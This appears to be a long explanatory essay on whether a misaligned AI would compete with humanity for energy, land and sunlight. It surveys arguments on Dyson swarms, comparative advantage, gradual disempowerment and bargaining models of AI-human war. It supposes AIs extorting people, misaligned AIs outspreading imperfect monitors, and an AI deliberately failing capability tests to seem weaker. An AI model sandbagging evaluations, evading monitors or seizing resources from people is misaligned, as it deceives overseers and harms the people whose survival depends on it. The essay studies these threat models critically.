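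A larger supply of energy postpones scarcity for an AI with an insatiable goal, but doesn't end it. The Sun gives off 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. If an AI already used as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun, and its use doubled every year, it would use the Sun's entire output 31 years later.

An AI that wanted only a limited amount of energy could leave enough for humans. In a sunny place, a solar farm might average 40 watts of electricity per square metre over day and night. Supplying 20 terawatts would then take 500,000 square kilometres of panels, about the area of Spain. This would be a huge project, but the world's deserts have room for it many times over. If demand then doubled another six or seven times, the panels would cover more than a quarter of the world's land, and it would be hard to keep them off farms and forests.

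### Waste heat

Earth would become too hot before an AI could use that much energy on its surface. A computer turns practically all of its electricity into heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, which it does faster when it is warmer. Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming with a simple formula:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

T₀ is the surface temperature without the waste heat, about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, averaged over Earth's whole surface. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is the share of that sunlight Earth reflects, about 0.3.

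All the energy people use today releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, which warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. For waste heat alone to warm Earth by 1°C, it would have to reach 3.3 watts per square metre, or about 1,700 terawatts in total. Data centres would use that much power after 15 doublings, which would take 75 years if their use doubled every five years, or 15 years if it doubled every year. If they used as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and it came from a source such as nuclear fusion, the average surface temperature would be about 86°C.

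The formula probably understates the warming. For the industrial regions of America and Europe in 2100, it gives 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. If demand kept doubling, making machines efficient enough to cut waste heat to a tenth would delay any given temperature by only 3.3 doublings. Balbi and Lingam calculate that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years even if its energy use grew by 1% a year.

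Solar power adds less heat than fusion because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. It still adds some, because dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected. If a desert reflects 30% of sunlight and the panels on it reflect 10%, the panels absorb an extra 20% of the light that hits them. If they turn 20% of all the light that hits them into electricity, they add about one unit of heat for each unit of electricity they produce.

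Waste heat gives a growing AI a good reason to leave Earth, which supports the hopeful view. But the heat would harm people long before it damaged the machines, since computer chips routinely run at temperatures that would kill a person. An AI that didn't care about people might put up with a much hotter planet as long as building on Earth was easier than building in space.

### Data centres in orbit

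Companies have started trying to put data centres in space, but so far they have mostly plans and permits. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed the rocket company SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. SpaceX must have one working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the full number by 2040, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). The company has a little over 11,000 satellites of any kind in orbit, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

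In its application, quoted in a notice from the FCC (2026), SpaceX describes the system as a "first step" towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power. The company aims to add 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit each year, nearly twice what all the world's data centres drew on average in 2025. At that rate, it would take 200 years to match the 20 terawatts that people use today.

SpaceX itself says that putting 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit each year would take thousands of annual launches. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) counts about 145 launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared for Starship, the company's largest rocket, which has reached orbit only twice. Canales also reviewed four independent cost models, which estimate that computing in orbit would cost between one and a half and more than three times as much as on the ground. Canales expects a pilot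 fleet at most, but used to work at Viasat, a satellite company that asked the FCC to reject the plan.

Heat is a problem in orbit too. Space is cold, but a vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite holds its heat much like a thermos. The astrophysicist Adam Becker makes this point in ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) and calls the million-satellite plan "a fantasy". Cooling a data centre in orbit is physically possible, but the radiators would be large and heavy. At 60°C, an ideal radiator gives off about 700 watts per square metre from each side. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need about 0.7 square kilometres of radiators, and more in practice, because they would also absorb heat from the Sun and Earth.

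Other companies are also investing in orbital data centres. Google has booked a launch for its Project Suncatcher satellites (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). Nvidia worked with SpaceX to redesign its latest AI computing platform for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). If launches become cheap enough, or if data centres on the ground have to wait many years for a grid connection, orbital data centres could become the better choice and reduce some of the demand on electricity and water supplies.

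Low orbits are also a limited resource that people already use. The American Astronomical Society opposed SpaceX's plan because the satellites would be bright enough to spoil observations of the night sky. Becker warns that collisions could set off a chain reaction of debris among weather and communications satellites.

### Why the nearest resources go first

An AI would start on Earth, with the chips, power stations and factories that people have built. To use the asteroids or the Sun, it would need rockets, mines and solar collectors, and it would have to build the first ones with Earth's materials and energy. So competition could be worst early on, when the AI would need a large part of what people have, even though that is a tiny part of what the solar system holds.

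Suppose an AI uses 10 terawatts, which is half of what people use and less than a trillionth of what the Sun gives off. If the AI can build new power stations only on Earth for the next 20 years, the extra energy available in space won't help anyone who needs electricity during those years. An AI would be especially reluctant to wait if it were racing a rival, or if it wanted to reach distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

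Materials raise the same problem. Earth has only 0.0003% of the solar system's mass, but it is a large part of the rock and metal within easy reach. Nearly all of the remaining mass is in the Sun and the giant planets, mostly as hydrogen and helium, and Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets.

People who expect an AI to leave reply that other sources need only be slightly more attractive than Earth. They suggest that humans could make Earth's resources harder to take, or make those in space easier to reach, for example through cheaper launches. An early AI would also be weaker and more dependent on humans than a later one, so it might want their resources most when it was least able to seize them.

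### Would a superintelligence leave Earth its sunlight?

If an AI gets through this early period and people are still alive, it could build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg calculated that self-replicating machines could take Mercury apart to build it in about 31 years, with most of the work done in the last four. If the swarm doubled in size every year, it would go from catching 1% of the Sun's light to catching all of it in less than seven years, so people on Earth would notice little change in their sunlight until near the end.

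Some people who want AI development to go faster argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputes this in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so an AI collecting the Sun's energy would lose only that fraction by letting sunlight reach Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77, which is about the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily spare the money, but that doesn't mean he would give it to anyone who asked, and Yudkowsky argues that the same is true of a superintelligence and Earth's sunlight.

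A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that wanted people to live would hardly need the rest of the solar system to supply that energy. But an AI with no interest in human survival would have no reason to leave people even this small amount.

The argument depends on the assumption that at least one superintelligence would want all the light it could get. Yudkowsky thinks developers would build one that did, because if OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

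Many readers replied that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times $77. Yudkowsky answers that Arnault gives to causes he cares about. If he handed out $77 at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, without reaching most of the things $77 could pay for.

But humanity differs from a random cause because people already exist, would have built the AI, and would be asking to keep something they have always had. One reader compared humanity to the founder of a business that makes $77 a year. A billionaire takes over the business, builds it into a fortune of $170 billion, and is asked to keep paying the founder $77 a year to live on. Most people would expect the billionaire to agree.

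The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman have argued that an AI might care about people slightly, even if it cared far more about other things. Slight concern could be enough to keep people alive. An AI that captured all of the Sun's energy could leave Earth its sunlight by giving up about half a billionth of the total. If the AI also used other stars, Earth's sunlight would be an even smaller share of its energy.

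The best objection to Yudkowsky's conclusion relies on the AI's concern for people, not on the size of the solar system, so it leaves the narrower argument intact. The AI would also have to care about people as they are. An AI with a slight preference for something like human happiness might satisfy it with simulated brains that take up much less room than people do. It might also have slight preferences that are bad for people, such as a liking for power over them.

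### What a gap in the swarm would cost

The price could also be much higher than $77, because Earth moves. Collectors at Mercury's distance would circle the Sun in about 88 days, while Earth takes a year, so each collector would repeatedly pass between Earth and the Sun. The AI could turn each collector edge-on as it passed, creating a gap that followed Earth. A simpler design would leave a permanent ring empty, so that sunlight could reach Earth throughout its orbit. Seen from the Sun, that ring would cover about 94,000 times as much of the sky as Earth does.

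The $77 figure also treats the Sun as a single point of light, but the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, so the light on its way to Earth passes through an area much wider than the planet. The table gives the share of the Sun's output that would escape through each kind of gap.

| Gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Moving gap, if the Sun were a point | 0.000000045% | $77 |
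| Permanent ring, if the Sun were a point | 0.0043% | $7.2 million |
| Moving gap, with the Sun's real size | 0.0014% | $2.3 million |
| Permanent ring, with the Sun's real size | 0.74% | $1.3 billion |

An AI willing to spend a millionth of its income on people, equivalent to $170,000, could afford only the first of these. It could lower the cost of the others by placing more collectors farther out to catch the light that passed through the gap and missed Earth, but it would have to build and maintain those collectors.

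To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to point the swarm's radiators away from Earth as well as leave a gap for sunlight. The swarm would have to get rid of the energy it collected, and if it radiated heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now gets in sunlight. With the sunlight from the gap, that would be about twice as much power as today, enough to raise Earth's average temperature by more than 50°C. An AI that cared slightly about people might still take both measures, but people would be relying on it to design the swarm around them and to keep it that way for as long as they wanted to live on Earth.

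### Would AI and people occupy different niches?

Another hopeful argument is based on nature, where very different creatures mostly coexist. Its supporters describe three kinds of relationship. In mutualism, both sides benefit. People give gut bacteria a home, and the bacteria help with digestion. Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among gelada monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone. In avoidance, each side could harm the other but finds it easier to keep away, as swimmers do with jellyfish. In indifference, one side barely notices the other, as with people and most plankton.

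On this view, greater intelligence need not make things worse. An AI that could easily kill people could also easily avoid them or work with them. A superintelligence might also care about things that people can't imagine, just as people spend much of their effort on money, love and jokes while bacteria compete for carbon.

The examples show that a large difference in ability doesn't always lead to extermination, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. Most pairs of species never compete for anything important, so counting every pair makes peace look more common than it is among species that do compete. The count also leaves out species that lost and died out.

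Whether there is enough for both depends partly on whether people and AI need the same scarce resources. In the 1930s, the biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of single-celled *Paramecium* together on the same food, and one drove the other to extinction. When he paired the losing species with a third that fed in a different part of the tube, both survived. People and AI would both use energy, land and a planet's capacity to lose heat, even if they had nothing else in common. People have developed more refined tastes but still have physical needs, and their money, love and jokes still depend on farms, mines and power stations.

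Indifference is the least reassuring of the three relationships. People who clear a rainforest for cattle usually have nothing against the frogs that live there. Greater ability has made the harm worse, because people can clear far more forest with bulldozers than with axes. Avoidance requires an affordable place to go, so for an AI, outer space has to become cheap to use before Earth becomes crowded.

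Mutualism would protect people better, but only while they were useful to AI. Farmers keep bees in their orchards because pollinating the trees by hand would cost more than keeping the hives. A cheap enough pollinating machine would remove that reason.

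## Could people keep their share by trading with AI?

An AI that gained more by trading with people than by doing without them would have a selfish reason to leave them enough to live on. The hope that this would protect people is based on the economic idea of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other things to do that task than anyone else would. It can have this advantage even if another party does every task better.

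### Why the better producer still trades

Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for MIRI, illustrates the idea with two countries that make hotdogs and buns. Freedonia is faster at both.

| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Suppose each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia would need 26 hours of work and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia bakes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, and both have everything they wanted.

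The swap works because Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each hotdog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Both countries gain at any price between those two figures, and here the price is 2 buns. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at everything, it would still give up 2.25 buns per hotdog, so it would still gain from the swap, but it would save 3.6 seconds of work instead of an hour.

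The economics writer Noah Smith applied this to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Smith imagines a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time from making deals. People can copy an AI, so it doesn't run short of hours the way a person does, but each copy needs computing power, which is limited at any moment.

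In the essay's main example, which Smith reposted in 2026 in the newsletter Noahpinion, a gigaflop of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in that hour and would produce less doing anything else. The total is $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the human is the doctor, but less than $1,200 if the AI is the doctor and the human does other work. So the human keeps the job, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in it.

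Many readers objected that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that more AI would make society richer, which would increase demand for AI and so raise the value of its best use. If income per person reached $10 million a year, a patient might happily pay $2,000 to see a human doctor.

Smith claims only that this is possible. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage implies some human work will stay valuable, but it doesn't predict how much that work will pay, how many jobs there will be, or who will get the gains.

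### When AI and people need the same energy

Smith concedes that the argument could fail if AI and people compete for the same scarce resource. People don't need computing power, but they do need energy. Smith writes that if companies could make more computing power just by using more energy, it might be profitable to let people starve and use the energy to run more AI.

Suppose a person earns $50 a day and needs 20 kilowatt-hours of energy a day for food, heating and everything else. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that energy costs $4. If AI companies can earn $5 from a kilowatt-hour, they may bid the price up to nearly $5, and the same energy will cost almost $100. The person still has a comparative advantage in something, and may still have a job, but can't live on the pay.

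Markets have deprived people of necessities before. Smith notes that agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and that growing crops for export may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

Smith doubts that AI would starve people, partly because energy isn't the main limit on computing power. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed much less, so something else must account for most of the increase. Smith also expects governments to tax or limit AI's energy use before they let people starve. In the 2026 repost, Smith advocates laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

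The current shortage of memory chips supports Smith's first point. But chip factories are a bottleneck today partly because they take so much skilled human work to build and run. If AI and robots could do that work, energy and materials would matter more.

### Why horses lost their jobs

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes each party will survive. Working horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that the United States still lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

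Smith's explanation is that horses needed scarce resources besides feed. Feed was getting cheaper, but horses also took up urban land for stables and people's time to look after them. Owners could earn more by using that land and time for something else.

A person's land can likewise be worth more to someone else than the person's work. Freedonia saves one hour by trading with Sylvania. If Freedonia could take Sylvania's land at little risk and save five hours by using it, Freedonia would do better to take the land. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could often gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them.

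But people, unlike horses, can own land. If AI companies want a farmer's field, the farmer can charge them a high rent, so competition for land could make the farmer rich, though it would make a tenant poorer. Ownership protects the farmer only if the AI respects property or someone can force it to. Many Native Americans lost land that their peoples had lived on for thousands of years.

### Wages when machines can do every job

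*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what would happen to wages if AI respected property. It divides all work into small tasks, some of which need much more computing than others, and machines take over those that need the least first. The tasks complement each other, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, so adding machines for some tasks makes the work of the people who do the rest more valuable. This stops when machines can do every task, because a worker then adds no more than one extra machine would and earns what a machine earns.

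With the starting values in Korinek and Suh's simulation, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.40 units of output to 0.50. Meanwhile output grows by 18% a year, enough to multiply it fivefold in a decade, and almost all of the growth goes to the owners of machines.

Wages can collapse before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than the economy can build more machines. In a scenario where full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates many jobs but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages also collapse in this case, but begin to recover around the ninth year.

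Scarce resources make the outlook worse. Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, and that receives a tenth of total income. Even if automation is slow and some tasks always remain for people, wages in the model peak after about ten years, and after about 25 they fall to what a machine earns for the same work. The scarce resource limits how many machines are worth building, so eventually there are too few machines to keep human work valuable.

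Korinek and Suh also find ways wages could hold up. Societies might keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs, such as those of judges and priests, for people. They could slow automation, which would raise wages but sacrifice a growing part of output. Or AI might speed up research so much that even a worker worth no more than one machine would earn more and more.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computing power grows without limit and finds that wages approach the cost of the computing that could do the same work. Suppose an AI needs 100 units of computing power to do an accountant's work for a day, and each unit could earn $2 elsewhere. No firm would pay the accountant more than $200 a day, however rich the economy became.

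Restrepo's basic model partly contradicts Smith's reply to readers. Smith expects the value of AI's best use to rise without limit as society gets richer, but in the model the value of a unit of computing power levels off, and so do wages.

Workers' share of total income then falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that all the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher estimate for brains, eight billion people would contribute less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total computing power.

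But Restrepo also proves that wages as a whole would be higher than before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them at least that much. The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, the zone has to compete with AI for them, and wages could fall. Restrepo expects this effect to be limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it didn't, Restrepo adds, the combined total of wages and income from scarce resources would still rise, though this helps only people who own some of those resources.

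The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, workers with no machines would earn 0.50, the same as after full automation. When their wages fall from 1.40 to 0.50, workers lose only what machines had added to their pay.

### How useful do people have to be?

These wage models leave out force and assume that somebody enforces contracts. Mohseni's model covers trade, threats and goodwill together. People and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, of which people get a share x. Their well-being is

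u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in people's hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their well-being was about 0.632. This is the pre-AI baseline, b_H. By making people's resources more productive, AI lets them reach the baseline with a smaller share, x_h, which equals 1/s. If s is 4, they need 25%.

The AI produces κ (kappa) units of whatever it wants from each unit of resources, as long as people get at least a share x̄ (x-bar). That share is enough to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure the AI relies on. If people get less, the AI produces only a fraction θ (theta) as much. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them.

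Suppose the AI doesn't care about people. If it keeps everything, it produces κθ. If it leaves people a share x that is at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x), which is better for the AI only if x is below 1 − θ. People do better than before AI only if x is above x_h. So a deal that benefits both is possible only if

θ < 1 − (the larger of x_h and x̄)

The AI's capability, κ, doesn't appear in this condition because it raises the AI's potential output with and without people by the same proportion. With s = 4, the limit on θ is 0.75, or lower if x̄ is more than 25%. The table assumes x̄ is 10%.

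| Independence (θ) | Largest share the AI could leave people without losing by the deal | People's well-being with that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.950 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.865 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.632 (same as before AI) |
| 0.85 | 15% | 0.451 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0 |

At θ = 0.85, the AI still gains from trading with people, but it won't give them enough in return to restore what they had. So comparative advantage alone doesn't let people keep their share. What they add also has to be worth more to the AI than the resources they need.

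Competition between AIs for human partners could raise people's share to at most 1 − θ. Economic growth helps more. If s rose to 20, people would need only 5% of the resources to reach the baseline, and x̄ would become the larger of the two shares. The limit on θ would then be 0.90.

Mohseni finds a parallel in biology. Almost all complex cells contain mitochondria, which began as independent organisms and now do essential work for the cell. But *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do the work it needed from them.

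### What people would have if talks failed

Even if a deal could leave people better off than they were before AI, they might not get it. In bargaining theory, each side refuses any deal worse than what it would have if talks failed, but that fallback can be much worse than what it had before the two sides met. A shopkeeper who pays a protection racket is better off than if the racketeers burned down the shop, but worse off than if they had never come.

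For example, suppose an AI can produce nothing without people, but has nearly all the bargaining power because it can wait longer. Let s be 4 and x̄ be 10% again. If failed talks would reduce people's well-being to 20% below baseline, they will accept any deal that keeps it above 0.506, which takes a share of about 18%. If failed talks would reduce it to 60% below baseline, they will accept as little as 0.253. The AI would then leave them 10%, the minimum that keeps them working. Their well-being would be 0.330, about half of what it was before AI, even though the AI depends on them completely.

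Even without violence, people would lose if talks failed and the AI stopped cooperating and outbid them for land and energy. But if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them, they would lose nothing when talks failed, so they could refuse any deal that left them worse off than before.

People's leverage over the AI comes from the work they could withhold and the damage they could do. Mohseni uses γ (gamma) for the damage they could do if talks failed, as a share of what the AI could produce at full productivity with all the resources. The threat of that damage raises the limit on what the AI would leave them from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. If the AI is fully independent (θ = 1) and people need 25% of the resources, they have to be able to destroy more than 25% of its potential output.

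A threat becomes weaker as the AI becomes more capable. The ability to destroy 30 units of output would be enough against an AI that could produce 100, but not against one that could produce 1,000. The same is true of courts and treaties, because a fixed penalty matters less to an AI as its output grows. The relationship would also no longer benefit both sides, since the AI would be better off if people didn't exist.

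### How much would the AI have to care?

When an AI neither needs people nor fears them, it will leave them enough only if it cares about them. Mohseni measures this by α (alpha), the weight the AI gives to people's well-being. It gives the remaining weight, 1 − α, to its own output. At θ = 1, both sides can do better than they would without each other only if α is greater than

κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

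If κ is 10 and people need 25% of the resources, leaving them that share means the AI gives up 2.5 units of output and people gain 0.632 of well-being. This is worthwhile to the AI only if α is above about 0.80. If κ is 100, the AI gives up 25 units, and α has to be above about 0.98. These minimums rise to 0.87 and 0.99 if the AI also has nearly all the bargaining power.

Mohseni warns that the numbers depend on the units used for output and well-being. But whatever the units, the required α approaches 1 if κ keeps rising while people's needs stay the same. This assumes that the AI's goal is insatiable, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to it compared with their value to people.

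If people's productivity rises as fast as the AI's, the required α stops rising. With κ at 100 and s at 40, people need only 2.5% of the resources, and the required α is 0.80 again. Mohseni replies that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point. A satiable goal would also keep the required α below some limit.

The result about trade doesn't depend on insatiable goals, but it threatens people only if AI becomes very independent. Mohseni assumes that θ will rise and γ will fall as AI improves, but the model can't be used to test this assumption. If new tasks for people keep appearing, θ may never get close to 1. The conclusion at θ = 1 is also nearly a truism, because an AI that doesn't need people, fear them or care about them has no reason to leave them anything it wants. The results are more informative at lower values of θ, where people can still be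 useful but end up poorer.

Competition between AIs might also eliminate care for people. Suppose aligned AIs leave people 25% of their resources, misaligned ones leave nothing, and AIs spread in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch 40% of the misaligned AIs and confiscate half of their resources, the average penalty is 20%. This is less than the 25% aligned AIs give away, so misaligned AIs spread faster. If monitors catch 60%, the average penalty is 30%, and misaligned AIs die out. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, each misaligned AI means one fewer reliable monitor, and misaligned AIs will take over once they exceed a sixth of the total.

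### Who would keep the leverage?

An AI could depend heavily on people without most people having any leverage. Suppose a task is worth $100 to an AI, and ten groups of technicians can do it equally well. Each group could earn $20 elsewhere. If one group asks for $50, another can do it for $49, and so on until the price approaches $20. If all ten groups bargain together, or only one group can do the task, the technicians can hold out for much more, because they control a chokepoint, something the AI needs and can't get from anyone else.

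Computer chips could be such a chokepoint, and governments might restrict their supply to control AI. In Mohseni's example, a small elite controls what the AI depends on. The elite stays above its pre-AI baseline until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. Everyone else needs a well-aligned AI much earlier to stay above theirs. Average well-being can be above the baseline while most people are below it.

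So control of chips could protect most people only if whoever controls the chips shares the benefits. The same is true if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own. Most people would then be bargaining with the people who control the AI, and α is how much those people care about everyone else.

### Losing influence without a fight

People could lose their leverage without anyone trying to take it. In 2025, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a process they called gradual disempowerment. In their argument, as summarised by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity*, AI replaces people's work and then their economic decisions. It produces more and more of the culture they consume, and may exploit their psychological weaknesses. It also runs more of the government, efficiently but with less democratic participation. Institutions gradually stop serving people,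 and nobody can reverse the change.

According to Mohseni, Kulveit and colleagues argue that states and economies have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thinking. A government that depends on income tax needs its citizens to be healthy enough to work and willing to pay. If it could raise the same money from data centres, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Mohseni cites research on oil suggesting that states are less accountable when they depend little on their citizens' taxes.

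*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the AI and other capital. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners, who are human. If AIs earn wages, people can tax them. Competition might also keep AI wages low, because companies can quickly make more AI workers. On this view, power would become concentrated among a small number of people, but humanity as a whole wouldn't lose it. The essay estimates that, if developers solve technical alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

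This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it hardly applies to people who own almost nothing, who would depend on tax-funded transfers. These transfers could be generous, since a 10% tax on an economy ten times the size of today's would raise as much as everyone in the world now earns. But voters would have to win that tax from owners who no longer needed their work, and the state would have to be able to collect it from AI companies.

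Jedlička doubts that people would give up their influence so quietly. Kulveit and colleagues describe one loss of influence leading to another, but Jedlička argues that losses also provoke resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers in creative industries have already gone on strike over AI, and many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Countries also differ, so disempowerment in one might not spread to all. Jedlička thinks this makes a smooth decline less likely and serious social conflict more likely.

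The historical examples are weak evidence that resistance would succeed, since Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers. If workers organise before AI can replace them, they can bargain for a share of ownership or a guaranteed income, though they would still need some way to enforce the deal later. Once replaced, they could no longer gain leverage by striking, but they may still have votes, courts and the threat of unrest.

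## Why might competition end in war instead of a bargain?

War harms both sides far more than strikes or riots do, because it destroys factories, power stations and lives. Two sides that agreed on a division beforehand could share what the fighting would have destroyed. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes go to war anyway. Researchers call the approach built on this question the bargaining model of war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to AI and argues that the usual obstacles to a deal would be especially large.

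### What each side would accept

Suppose an AI and people have to divide a stock of resources of size 1. If they fight, the AI wins with probability p, the war destroys a fraction d of the stock, and the winner takes the rest. On average, the AI gets p(1 − d) from fighting, so it will accept any share at least that large. People get (1 − p)(1 − d) on average, so they will let the AI have up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides prefer any division between these limits to fighting, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

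If each side is equally likely to win and war would destroy a fifth of the stock, the AI will accept any share of the stock above 0.4, and people will concede any share below 0.6. The width of this range always equals d, the fraction of the stock that war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | What people would keep in a deal |
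|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 72% to 92% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% to 28% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% to 0.2% |

A deal in this range may not resemble the current division of resources. People now own almost everything, so an AI with even odds of winning would prefer war to the status quo, and people would have to hand over at least 40% to avoid one. This would be keeping the peace by giving in to extortion, and it wouldn't stop the AI from demanding more when it is stronger.

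Goldstein's argument concerns AGIs that are roughly as powerful as humans, have goals that conflict with people's, and can anticipate how people will respond. They might fight with cyberattacks, biological weapons or drones, but would risk losing. Goldstein sets aside AIs that are far stronger than humanity, like the one in the last row. Such an AI would lose almost nothing by fighting people, so it would have little reason to bargain with them, just as people don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill. A deal still exists in the model, but it is worth almost nothing to people.

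Such AIs wouldn't need a government to start a war. Goldstein suggests they could begin by going on strike, then pool money and protect one another, and eventually collect taxes. They could also fight a civil war inside a weak state, as loosely organised guerrillas do. The model treats each side as a single rational actor in all these cases. This is a large simplification, since humanity has never acted as one.

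### When both sides expect to win

The first obstacle to a deal is disagreement about who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the stock, the winner would take the rest, and people and the AI each believe they have a 70% chance of winning. Each expects fighting to yield 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the original stock and refuses to accept less in a deal. Together they demand 1.12 times the stock, so no division can satisfy both.

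A bargain is still possible when both sides are slightly overconfident. If war would destroy a fifth of the stock, a deal exists as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 125%, so each could believe it had a 62% chance. If war would destroy half the stock, a deal would exist even if both sides were certain of victory.

Goldstein gives many reasons why an AI's strength would be hard to judge. Scores on multiple-choice tests don't show how likely it is to win a war. Nobody has fought an AI, so there is no record to learn from. Weapons designed to kill people may not damage a computer. Developers don't write an AI's plans line by line and often can't tell how it will pursue a goal, especially in situations unlike its training.

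But two sides that have no idea who would win might both guess 50%, and they could then make a deal. Goldstein therefore needs to explain why the guesses would differ, and offers three reasons. AIs and people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Each side gains by bluffing, and a bluff is more convincing when the truth is hard to check. People may also assume that AIs will always be obedient tools, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%. They would then demand at least 80% of the stock, leaving the AI at most 20%, which it would accept only if it thought its own chance was 25% or less.

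The two sides can't always reach a bargain by showing each other their capabilities. If an AI revealed a flaw in a power grid to prove that it could shut the grid down, engineers would fix the flaw. Goldstein proposes war games, better tests of military abilities, and more research into how AI systems reach their decisions. These would help people judge an AI's strength, though an AI that wanted to seem weak might fail the tests on purpose.

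### Fighting now to avoid being weaker later

Even if both sides agree on their odds of winning a war, they may expect those odds to change. Suppose people and an AI divide one unit of resources in each of eleven rounds. In the first round, each side would have a 50% chance of winning a war. Then the AI suddenly improves, and it would have a 90% chance in each of the other ten rounds. The winner of a war takes all the resources from then on, but the war permanently reduces each round's resources by a fifth.

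If people fight in the first round, they have a 50% chance of getting 80% of eleven units, which is worth 4.4 units. If they wait, the AI can give them at most the whole unit in the first round. In each of the ten later rounds, the AI could expect 0.72 units from fighting, so it would leave them no more than 0.28. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 10 × 0.28 = 3.8 units, so people do better by fighting at once.

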